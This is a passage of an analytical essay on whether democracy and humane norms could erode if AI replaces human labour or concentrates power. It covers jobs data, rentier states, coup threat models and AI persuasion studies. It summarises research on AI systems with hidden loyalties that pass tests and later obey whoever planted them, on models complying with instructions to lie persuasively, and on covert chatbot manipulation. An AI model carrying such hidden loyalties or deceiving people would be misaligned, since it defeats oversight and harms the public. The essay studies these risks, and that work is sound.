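These cases don't show how likely a humane norm is to fall in any one year. No one has a list of the settled norms that societies have held and how long each lasted, which such an estimate would require. The Mine Ban Treaty is a rare case with a known membership. Five of its 166 members left in about 27 years, or roughly one exit for every 800 or 900 years of combined membership. But all five border Russia, and their exits took effect within two months of one another. In 2024, the average rate would have been almost no help in judging whether Finland would leave. Democracies between the world wars failed at a much higher rate, with well over half collapsing within about twenty years.

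The nine cases are also not independent. The revolt in Saint-Domingue helped bring about the restrictions on freeing slaves in Virginia and Georgia, so one shock appears twice in the table. All nine come from Europe, its colonies and the United States, and a set drawn from China or the Ottoman Empire might look different.

Many humane norms are also too recent for their survival so far to be strong evidence that they will last. According to Tupy, Mauritania became the last country to outlaw slavery in 1981. Slavery has therefore been illegal everywhere for 45 years, after thousands of years of being legal in most places. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a similar argument about the short history of democracy.

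## If AI replaces human labour

Democracy's short history is more worrying because the conditions that produced it may not last. One of them may have been that employers, tax collectors and generals needed ordinary people. AI could end that need by replacing human labour, though job figures so far show only a small shift that way.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). We can learn little about AI's effect from totals like these, because AI may be reducing job opportunities for some office workers while the companies building it hire factory and construction workers.

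The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a gap of roughly 4.5 per cent. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a report by two research groups, which found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying more off. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

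Young people in occupations "exposed" to AI, where AI can do many of the tasks, seem to have suffered most. Using payroll records up to September 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers, while experienced workers kept their jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among the most exposed new graduates. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because workers there take longer to find new jobs.

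Other economists see little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This may not contradict the Census Bureau's result, since a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed, and a loss confined to the most exposed subjects is hard to detect among all graduates. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that workers with little exposure to AI account for about half of the recent fall in job-finding. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

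AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it is not close to replacing human labour. Claims about what would happen to democracy if it did are therefore still predictions.

### Why elites share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poor majority. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, summarises the model. Before democracy, the elite decides how much to tax itself and give to the poor. The poor can accept this or revolt, but a revolt may fail, and even a successful one destroys part of the economy.

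Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year and the poor get 30. If a revolt would certainly succeed but destroy half of the income, the poor would have 50 afterwards, so the elite must give them at least 20 more to keep the peace. If a revolt would destroy 80, the poor would have only 20 left, which is less than they already get, so the elite would not need to give them anything more.

A revolt that might fail is less of a threat. Let *Y* be total income, *s* the income of the poor, *d* the share that a revolt destroys and *p* its chance of success. If failed rebels end up with nothing, the smallest concession that prevents a revolt is

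*p*(1 − *d*)*Y* − *s*,

or zero if this is negative. In the first example, cutting the chance of success from certainty to 60 per cent reduces the concession from 20 to nothing. A government therefore doesn't have to make revolt impossible before it can stop conceding.

The elite also has a commitment problem. A bad harvest or a lost war may make revolt possible this year, but once the opportunity passes, the elite will have an incentive to cancel what it promised. Suppose the opportunity comes one year in ten. Even if the elite gave the poor everything in that year, the poor would get 100 that year and 30 in each of the other nine, an average of 37 a year. A successful revolt would give them 50 every year, so no temporary concession would be enough to prevent one.

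Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes even in years when they cannot revolt. A transfer of 20 every year leaves them as well off as a revolt would, and the elite keeps 50 instead of losing everything. If the poor could revolt in four years out of ten, the elite could prevent it with temporary concessions averaging 20 a year and keep the vote to itself. The poor therefore need the vote most when their chances to revolt are rare. If those chances disappear, they can no longer threaten revolt to win the vote, or to keep it if they already have it.

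Britain's Reform Act of 1832 partly fits. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But the Act gave the vote to people with property, not to the farm labourers who had rioted. Most labourers' households got the vote in 1884, without another revolt on that scale.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test, since crowds and strikes can frighten a government without privately owned guns. Von Knebel puts more weight on rulers' need for willing soldiers and money for wars, employers' need for an educated workforce, and growing equality, which made redistribution less alarming to the rich. France's conduct in its colonies supports the military explanation,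 since it abolished slavery in 1794 partly to win Black soldiers and restored it when peace reduced its need for them. AI is just as dangerous to democracy on von Knebel's account, because machines could replace soldiers and educated workers too.

### The pessimists' argument

Ben Garfinkel begins his case against assuming that democracy will last by noting that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until two centuries ago. Other trends have reversed after about two centuries. Some Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years, and witch-hunting in Europe spread rapidly in the sixteenth century but had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some changes do last, as Christianity, Islam and the state itself have. Nearly all of the old dictatorships also ruled farming societies, so they are a poor guide to industrial ones unless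 something brings back the conditions that favoured dictatorship.

Garfinkel thinks automation could do that. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy. Voters can divide up a landed estate more easily than a car factory, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the factory somewhere else. Public schools, which voters want, also give employers better workers. Refusing democracy also became riskier, because workers in cities could organise, conscripts had weapons and training, and a stoppage in one industry could halt others.

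If machines did the work, strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines might also put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people would live on welfare payments and might demand far larger ones. The rich could hardly claim to have earned their wealth. Garfinkel says he would bet against democracy, though he admits that theories of its origins are very hard to confirm.

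Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to the economy and culture, and in their account nobody has to plan the change. People influence companies and governments openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because companies and governments can't function without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind of influence does more than most people realise, and that AI would remove it in stages:

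1. Companies that replace people with AI undercut those that don't, so even reluctant owners have to follow.
2. Workers lose wages, which now make up about 60 per cent of US national income. They have less to spend, and companies produce less for them.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to keep people educated, productive and content.
4. AI takes over jobs in offices, courts, police forces and armies, where people could once have refused an order.
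5. Companies that profit from all this spend money on shaping laws and opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

The result could be "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but have little say in what happens. In the worse outcome, "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Public payments could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments would also make people more dependent on the state at a time when they had lost their economic leverage over it.

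Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that elites would agree to such payments. He argues that the rich have always depended on other people's work, and that if AI ended that dependence, they would have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to undo public education. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

History only partly supports the idea, central to the pessimists' case, that being needed protects people. Need protected workers who could withhold their labour or take it elsewhere. But it also gave masters a reason to stop other workers from doing either, as with landlords who badly needed their serfs and cotton planters who paid high prices for slaves. If AI replaced human labour, it would therefore take leverage mainly from people who have some now, such as employees who can resign, strike and vote.

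### Oil states and taxes on AI

The pessimists' main evidence from the present is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Such a state can still provide for its citizens. Kuwaitis receive generous benefits and had one of the strongest elected parliaments in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

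Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. The political economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory, was describing states that live on rents from abroad and need only a few people to collect them. A typical Gulf government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax those citizens, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

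This reply applies only to people who own AI. A person with no job and no shares has nothing to withhold, so it matters a great deal who the owners are. Goldstein and Salib describe four possibilities: the government owns one dominant system, a few companies compete, cheap models spread ownership widely, or AI systems own themselves. The first looks very much like an oil state, even though the rent comes from AI. They add that redistribution would spread ownership, because people could buy shares with the money. That is plausible, but voters would have to win the redistribution first.

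Some argue that if AI displaces most workers, most voters will want to tax AI and share the proceeds, and companies will still produce for people with money to spend. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over. English history offers some support for this view, since spending on poor relief recovered after labourers got the vote. Some older democracies also survived the mass unemployment of the 1930s, although people then expected the unemployed to be needed again.

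However, the people who lose their jobs may at first be a minority of voters, as young office workers are now, and the majority might treat them as a burden. In nineteenth-century England, people who had recently received poor relief could not vote for the guardians who set it. A rule like that is easy to pass while few people depend on public money, and it could still be in force when most do.

Goldstein and Salib also assume that the vote survives, because they say an elite can take it back only with broad consent or by a coup. In the American South, white Democrats used armed men and literacy tests to take the vote from Black citizens while the Fifteenth Amendment stayed in force. This happened even in Mississippi and South Carolina, where Black people were a majority of the population. They were a minority in the country as a whole, so their case is an imperfect guide to what could happen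 to most of a nation. But it does show that being a majority doesn't protect a group's vote when its opponents control the police and the courts and nobody outside steps in.

If the danger of revolt disappeared, elites would have less reason to preserve people's right to vote. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, so rulers could have more to fear than today. That is possible, but anyone being able to threaten mass destruction would be a more serious problem than low taxes on the rich. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI systems with their own goals might bargain with rulers for a share of the income, but this would not necessarily help people.

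Their last example is Norway, where the state controls a large income from oil and the government has remained responsive to voters. Norway was already a democracy where men and women could vote when companies found oil there in 1969, so it is good evidence that such an income doesn't destroy an established democracy. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay tax on their wages, which makes Norway weak evidence about a world without work.

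Collecting a tax on AI would also be difficult. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that governments raise more from taxes on labour than from anything else, and that multinational companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government could raise by taxing labour:

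(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how sharply people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent when capital gets 40 per cent of income, and below 10 per cent when capital gets 90 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on "tokens", the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. The country where people use the AI would collect it, so countries with no AI companies could benefit too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before AI replaces much human labour, while politicians still have a strong reason to care. This is a sensible answer to the commitment problem, but a partial one, because a later government can repeal a tax.

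### Whether people would still have work

Much of the pessimists' argument fails if people can still earn a good living. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over nearly all the tasks that people did in 1800. Cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things, and new machines created new jobs. But each of those machines did a narrow range of tasks, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new jobs as fast as people can, this pattern may not continue.

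Tabarrok, like Goldstein and Salib, also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can find work, because the better worker's time is limited. Suppose an AI can cook ten meals an hour and a person can cook five. If the AI could earn $100 in that hour designing drugs, each meal it cooks costs $10 in lost drug work. A person could therefore earn up to $50 an hour cooking five meals. The more valuable the AI's other work is, the more the person can earn.

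Now suppose that companies build so many AI systems that another hour of AI work costs only $1. A meal then costs 10 cents to cook, and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Readers who disagreed with Tabarrok asked why, then, there are so many fewer horses than there used to be. He replied that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and own the machines. Some people certainly can, so his argument again depends on who owns the AI.

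Customers may also prefer to have a person do some kinds of work. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet professionals still make a living because people want to watch humans play. The same may be true of some teaching, nursing and art. Such jobs might become more common as people get richer, but chess supports a few thousand professionals, which isn't evidence that there would be enough of these jobs for billions of workers.

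Good wages during the transition would be a poor guide to what comes later. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that waited for wages to fall before protecting people might act only after those people had lost most of their bargaining power.

Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, wants to use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote him as saying that tighter job markets "give workers options". A nurse or carer can go on strike, which someone who lives on a monthly payment can't do. How much leverage this gives depends on whether the work is needed. Strikers would have little if AI could do the work just as well and the government were paying them mainly to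 keep them busy, because the government would save money while they were on strike.

### Workers and people in the way

AI would weaken one of the oldest motives for cruelty. In most historical cases of labour coercion, people with power wanted the work itself. If machines can farm, sew and clean for less than it costs to feed and guard a captive, forced labour won't pay. Research on tractors in the American South suggests that some of the prejudice that justifies forced labour might fade too, although landowners there also evicted the sharecroppers they no longer needed.

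There are exceptions. The Islamic State's fighters enslaved Yazidi women mainly for sex, and the SS shot Jewish workers whose labour Germany needed. Cheap machines would not have removed the motive for either crime.

A partly automated economy could even see more coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, masters use more force when work becomes more valuable and when workers have fewer alternatives. If AI takes over office jobs while mines and building sites still need people, both conditions could hold. Demand for manual labour would rise because AI companies need minerals and data centres, and former office workers would have fewer alternatives. Where courts are weak, employers could then have more reason and more opportunity to coerce people. This is an inference from the model and isn't based on measurements.

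People whose labour nobody wanted have faced other dangers. Planters bought slaves but had the Cherokees expelled, and English landowners cut poor relief for farm labourers they didn't employ. Carvalho calls the destruction of indigenous societies under colonial rule the closest precedent for the outcome he fears.

In these cases, though, people were rarely mistreated only because their labour wasn't needed. The Cherokees held land that planters wanted, and English labourers cost taxpayers money. Unneeded people seem to have been in most danger when they owned or used something that powerful people wanted. People displaced by AI would still need land, food and electricity, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI companies would compete with them for land and energy.

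Many people whose labour nobody needs are safe today. Most pensioners will never work again, yet democracies spend heavily on them, and few politicians dare to cut pensions. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that people lose all protection when they stop being useful. But pensioners are protected because they can vote, most have younger relatives, and people who are still working expect to be old one day. People without votes or family ties have done much worse. A bishop's protest helped to halt the Nazis' gassing of disabled patients, who had relatives in every parish, but no German bishop spoke up in the same way for Jews.

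### How much abundance would help

If AI makes a country much richer, the rich can look after everyone with a smaller share of its income. Giving the poor 30 takes 30 per cent of a national income of 100, but only 3 per cent of an income of 1,000. Buchanan and Powell's theory that safety and plenty encourage inclusive morality gives another reason for hope, since people who feel secure may be more generous to strangers.

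Past growth has not reliably made societies more humane. Poor relief in England and Wales took a far smaller share of national income in 1881 than in 1821, although Britain had become much richer. Part of the fall may reflect less need. Cotton also made the American South richer, and its leaders became more committed to slavery.

Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much rich people give to those whose labour and votes they don't need. In the late twentieth century, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their national income. If AI multiplied incomes a hundredfold and its owners gave away the same share, the gift would equal 23 per cent of today's national income. That could keep the whole population out of poverty, provided the things people need to live had not become more expensive.

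Generosity would be cheap for the owners of AI only while housing, food and power cost little compared with what those owners were willing to give, and that condition may not hold. AI could make medicine, advice and entertainment very cheap, but it can't make more land, and it uses a lot of energy. Goldstein and Salib doubt that scarcity will ever end, because people keep wanting more and a growing population could absorb much of the extra output. If AI systems become consumers themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, they will add to the demand.

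A generous gift also would not protect people from being shut out of political life, and those who lived on it could do little if the donors changed their minds. For example, English farm labourers, who had no vote, could do little when Parliament cut their poor relief in 1834.

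## If AI helps a few people concentrate power

A ruler who can ignore voters and workers still needs officials to carry out his orders, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. If AI could do the officials' jobs, a few people might be able to rule without much cooperation from anyone else.

### How many people an order needs

Suppose an order takes 700 of a ruler's 1,000 police officers to carry out. If 200 refuse, the other 800 can still do it, but if 400 refuse, the order fails. If AI does half the work, 350 officers are enough. More than 650 would then have to refuse to stop the order, and the ruler can choose the 350 he trusts most. Even without AI, refusals were often too rare to stop an order. At Józefów, enough men in the German police battalion were willing to shoot for the massacre to go ahead.

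Selectorate theory, which Goldstein and Salib use in their defence of democracy, applies similar reasoning to money. A leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the supporters he needs. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend, and clinics built with it would be worth $200 to each of ten million citizens. If he needs six million supporters, cash would give them only $167 each, so he builds the clinics. If he needs only 50,000, cash would give them $20,000 each, so he hands out the cash instead.

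Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would stop favouring democracy, since an elected leader will still need a majority. That holds as long as elections decide who governs. A leader whose AI systems ran the army and the police might need the support of only a few hundred engineers and commanders, and could afford to make them all very rich.

But functionaries have also made cruelty worse. German municipal officials devised anti-Jewish measures that nobody in Berlin had ordered, and registrars in the American South turned away Black applicants regardless of the written rules. An AI registrar that applied the Fifteenth Amendment would have registered Jackson Giles to vote in Alabama, while one that followed the wishes of Alabama's constitutional convention would have rejected him. Replacing functionaries with AI removes both the zealots and the objectors, so a country's conduct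 depends more on whoever instructs the AI.

### Routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

1. A head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He no longer has to persuade soldiers to support a coup.
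2. The head of an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into its systems. They behave normally in tests, the armed forces adopt them, and they later obey the person who planted the loyalty.
3. A few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They use this lead to gain power until nobody can stop them.

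These dangers can combine, for example when a president and a company's chief executive work together. None of them requires AI to have its own goals.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their systems from helping with illegitimate seizures of power, to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to supervise the leading AI projects closely, to ban military AI that is under one person's control, and to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

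Most of these proposals would require more people to agree before anything drastic happens. The historical cases offer some support for that approach, since reversals tended to be slower when more people had to agree to them. But sharing a powerful system with more groups also gives more people a chance to misuse it, and auditors can only find a hidden loyalty if they have reliable ways to look for one. The people who would have to accept these limits could also later gain by removing them, so the rules would probably have to be in force before anyone had a decisive lead.

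### Police AI in China

The best evidence on AI and political control concerns facial recognition, a narrow technology that can identify faces in a crowd but can't do the work of government officials. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of protests and other unrest in Chinese prefectures with police contracts for facial-recognition software. After a quarter in which unrest was one standard deviation higher, the local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this software. The estimate was between 0.35 and 0.38 when the researchers used only the unrest they could predict from local weather and unrest elsewhere in China.

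It was harder to tell whether the software worked, because police bought most of it where there had already been unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather again. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures with more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other branches of local government, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run prefectures.

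Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The basic estimate of a quarter is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it is significant at the usual 5 per cent level in versions that allow for differences in population. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The study's findings on staff are the most relevant to functionaries. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small example of AI taking over functionaries' work, though the departments still needed officers to interpret the results and make arrests. The study did not examine whether those officers were more obedient than the patrol officers they replaced.

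The police contracts also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, so repression at home helped fund products that other governments could buy.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

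AI systems might refuse such orders themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models with a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping anyone take extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic argues that seizures of power have needed many people's help, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it applies the rule to its own requests too.

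OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarise it as a set of company-level rules that neither developers nor users can override, with more freedom below that level. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Human agency is one of them, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Such faithfulness is a problem when the human is an official with bad intentions, and the model then has to rely on the other values and the fixed rules. Ao and Wu note that xAI puts more emphasis on the user's control, within legal and safety limits. A government that disliked one company's rules could buy from a competitor.

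A company's models may not follow its published principles. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. Most complied and were persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused, so developers can evidently train a model to refuse such requests. Ao and Wu also cite experiments by the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues, in which machines carried out fully dishonest instructions far more readily than people did.

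These experiments tested lying and cheating, which are much easier to recognise than a coup. An official planning a coup would probably give an AI system many small tasks that looked like ordinary police work, such as checking addresses, ranking suspects or booking trains. An AI system that saw only one task at a time would have the same excuse as the people who ran the Nazi deportation trains.

AI refusal would also differ from human refusal because copies of one model will mostly make the same choice. Police officers decide individually, so a commander can work around the few who object. If a thousand copies of a model refuse, the commander has no willing copies to use instead, which makes a principled model a stronger obstacle than Major Trapp's dozen objectors. But anyone who can retrain the model could quickly make every copy comply, so the protection depends on controlling who may retrain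 the model or replace it with another.

Developers also have good reason to limit how far an AI system goes when it objects, since its judgement may be wrong. Anthropic asks Claude to decline openly and not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. An AI system trained to follow these rules would be a conscientious objector. Victims might still need someone to go further, as the German official Georg Duckwitz did when he revealed the plan to deport Denmark's Jews.

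### Persuading people to accept it

A ruler would need less force if AI could persuade people that his actions were right. In conversation, AI already persuades better than the most skilled people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems beat world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even after the experts had prepared and practised. The advantage came mainly from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

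Those experiments mostly concerned policy issues, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), tested moral judgement directly. Fifty-three people, most of them in their early twenties, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Forty-seven of the participants returned about two weeks later.

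| Average rating (higher is more immoral) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes lasted, although the further movement during the two weeks was too small to distinguish from chance. Views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the manipulation. That inference is weak, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

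A bigger concern is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Very high and very low ratings tend to move that way when people rate again, because some of them were partly due to chance. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because their average combines high and low ratings that would drift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this explanation out. Even if the effect is real, people who heard the case for leniency still thought the acts were wrong, and favouring a relative at work is far less serious than slavery or torture.

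A much larger experiment found almost no effect when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

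The two results are compatible. Teng and colleagues made people discuss the cases, while the hidden persuader could act only when its subject came up. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot about economic policy very often. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments with assigned conversations exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuades very well in studies, but there is no sign of it working on that scale in real politics.

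But a government can force people to have such conversations. The Nazi state did it through schools, where children had to listen. If every pupil had an AI tutor and one ministry wrote its instructions, the larger effects might apply. Small effects could also add up. If the hidden chatbot's effect had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 6 or 7 points in a year. Nobody has tested whether the effect continues at that rate.

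Costello and colleagues also found two defences in experiments with 3,996 Americans. A later correction reversed the false beliefs that AI had encouraged, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at spreading them. A dictator could remove both defences, because the first requires someone who is free to make the correction and the second requires a model whose owner wants it to be accurate.

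In many of the historical cases, such as American torture, people's beliefs changed only after the protection was gone, if they changed at all. AI persuasion may therefore matter less for starting a reversal than for getting people to accept it afterwards.

### How helpful AI could make people less cooperative

AI could also change norms without persuading anybody, by changing which conduct is rewarded. Ao and Wu explore this in a mathematical model where people use AI agents to deal with strangers. Each person can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get *R* each, and two cheats get *P* each. If one person cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

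Some people are selfish and care only about earnings. Others are "conditional cooperators", who get an extra benefit *b* from cooperating with someone who cooperates too, but don't want to be cheated. They can't tell the two types apart, so they cooperate only if they think the chance that the other person will do so is at least

(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

With the invented values *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *b* = 4, this threshold is one third. If only a quarter of people are conditional cooperators, they cheat like everyone else, and everyone earns 1.

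Now a company offers a "moral AI" that cannot cheat, and everyone can see who uses it. A conditional cooperator who meets one of its users knows she won't be cheated, so she cooperates. With these values, half of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI. All the selfish people choose an unconstrained AI, because it lets them cheat the moral AI's users.

| | Earnings before moral AI | Earnings with moral AI available |
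| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators who use it | 1 | 0.75 |
| Conditional cooperators who don't | 1 | 1.25 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.5 |

The users accept lower earnings because they value the cooperation itself. But Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more become more common over time, so selfish people multiply. In this example, conditional cooperators decline from a quarter of the population towards a seventh, at which point nobody wants the moral AI and everyone cheats again. Without the AI, conditional cooperators would have remained a quarter of the population.

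The result depends on whether users can avoid being cheated. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, everybody may adopt the moral AI and selfish people may gain no advantage, but worse outcomes are also possible. If people can't always see which AI others are using, fewer adopt the moral one and the decline stops sooner. A moral AI that occasionally lets its user cheat is more attractive, so people keep using it longer and the decline goes further.

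This is a theory without supporting data. Its weakest assumption is that people's values follow their earnings, because Dissenters in Britain kept opposing slavery even when this cost the country a lot of money. Still, the model describes a real problem for any rule that binds only those who accept it. Finland left the landmine treaty partly because Russia, which it borders, had never joined.

### How values could become permanent

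Most of the historical reversals eventually ended. Under value lock-in, one set of values would be so firmly entrenched in power that later change would be very unlikely. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in technically possible for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They do not claim that lock-in is likely.

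The first of the argument's three steps is that an institution could store its values exactly, as a digital mind that can judge new situations, with copies in many places. People could ask this mind how those values apply, whereas judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its drafters wanted.

The institution would then have to keep its AI staff loyal to those values as they learned new things. It could regularly restart copies of the original system and have them check the others, or put important decisions to a vote among many copies. If each copy goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, a majority vote among three goes wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and among five about 0.001 per cent. Voting doesn't help if all the copies share a fault. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving them different experiences to expose such faults. A very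 cautious institution could forbid the kinds of philosophical reasoning that might change its values. All this assumes that people learn how to give AI the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The three researchers assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. It would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or weapons of mass destruction.

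The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) by considering why values have changed so much in the past. Leaders die, they can't fully control what the next generation believes, and their institutions drift after they are gone. MacAskill thinks AI could remove each of these causes. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to copy his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. People may also design their successors, whether AI systems or children. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely supported him, and he wouldn't need to spy on them.

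Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Parents and companies that choose the values of every new mind would slow moral change, even if they meant well, if such change happens partly because older people die and younger ones think afresh. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

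### Whether anyone could dominate

Goldstein and Salib reply that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman skip the most important question, which is how a dominant institution could arise. No state or empire in history has been dominant in the sense Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist largely to prevent such an institution. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for AGI in a democracy to lead to a single unchallengeable power, and no reason why groups that disagree would agree to create one. They add that democracy becomes more valuable when mistakes could last longer, because voters can remove a bad government without knowing in advance which policies are best.

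Goldstein and Salib are right that technology alone doesn't produce lock-in. But the lack of a dominant institution in the past isn't very reassuring, since earlier rulers all depended on human functionaries and eventually died. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes ways such an institution might arise without the agreement that Goldstein and Salib find implausible. Germany's conservatives, for example, didn't mean to create a dictatorship when they helped Hitler into office.

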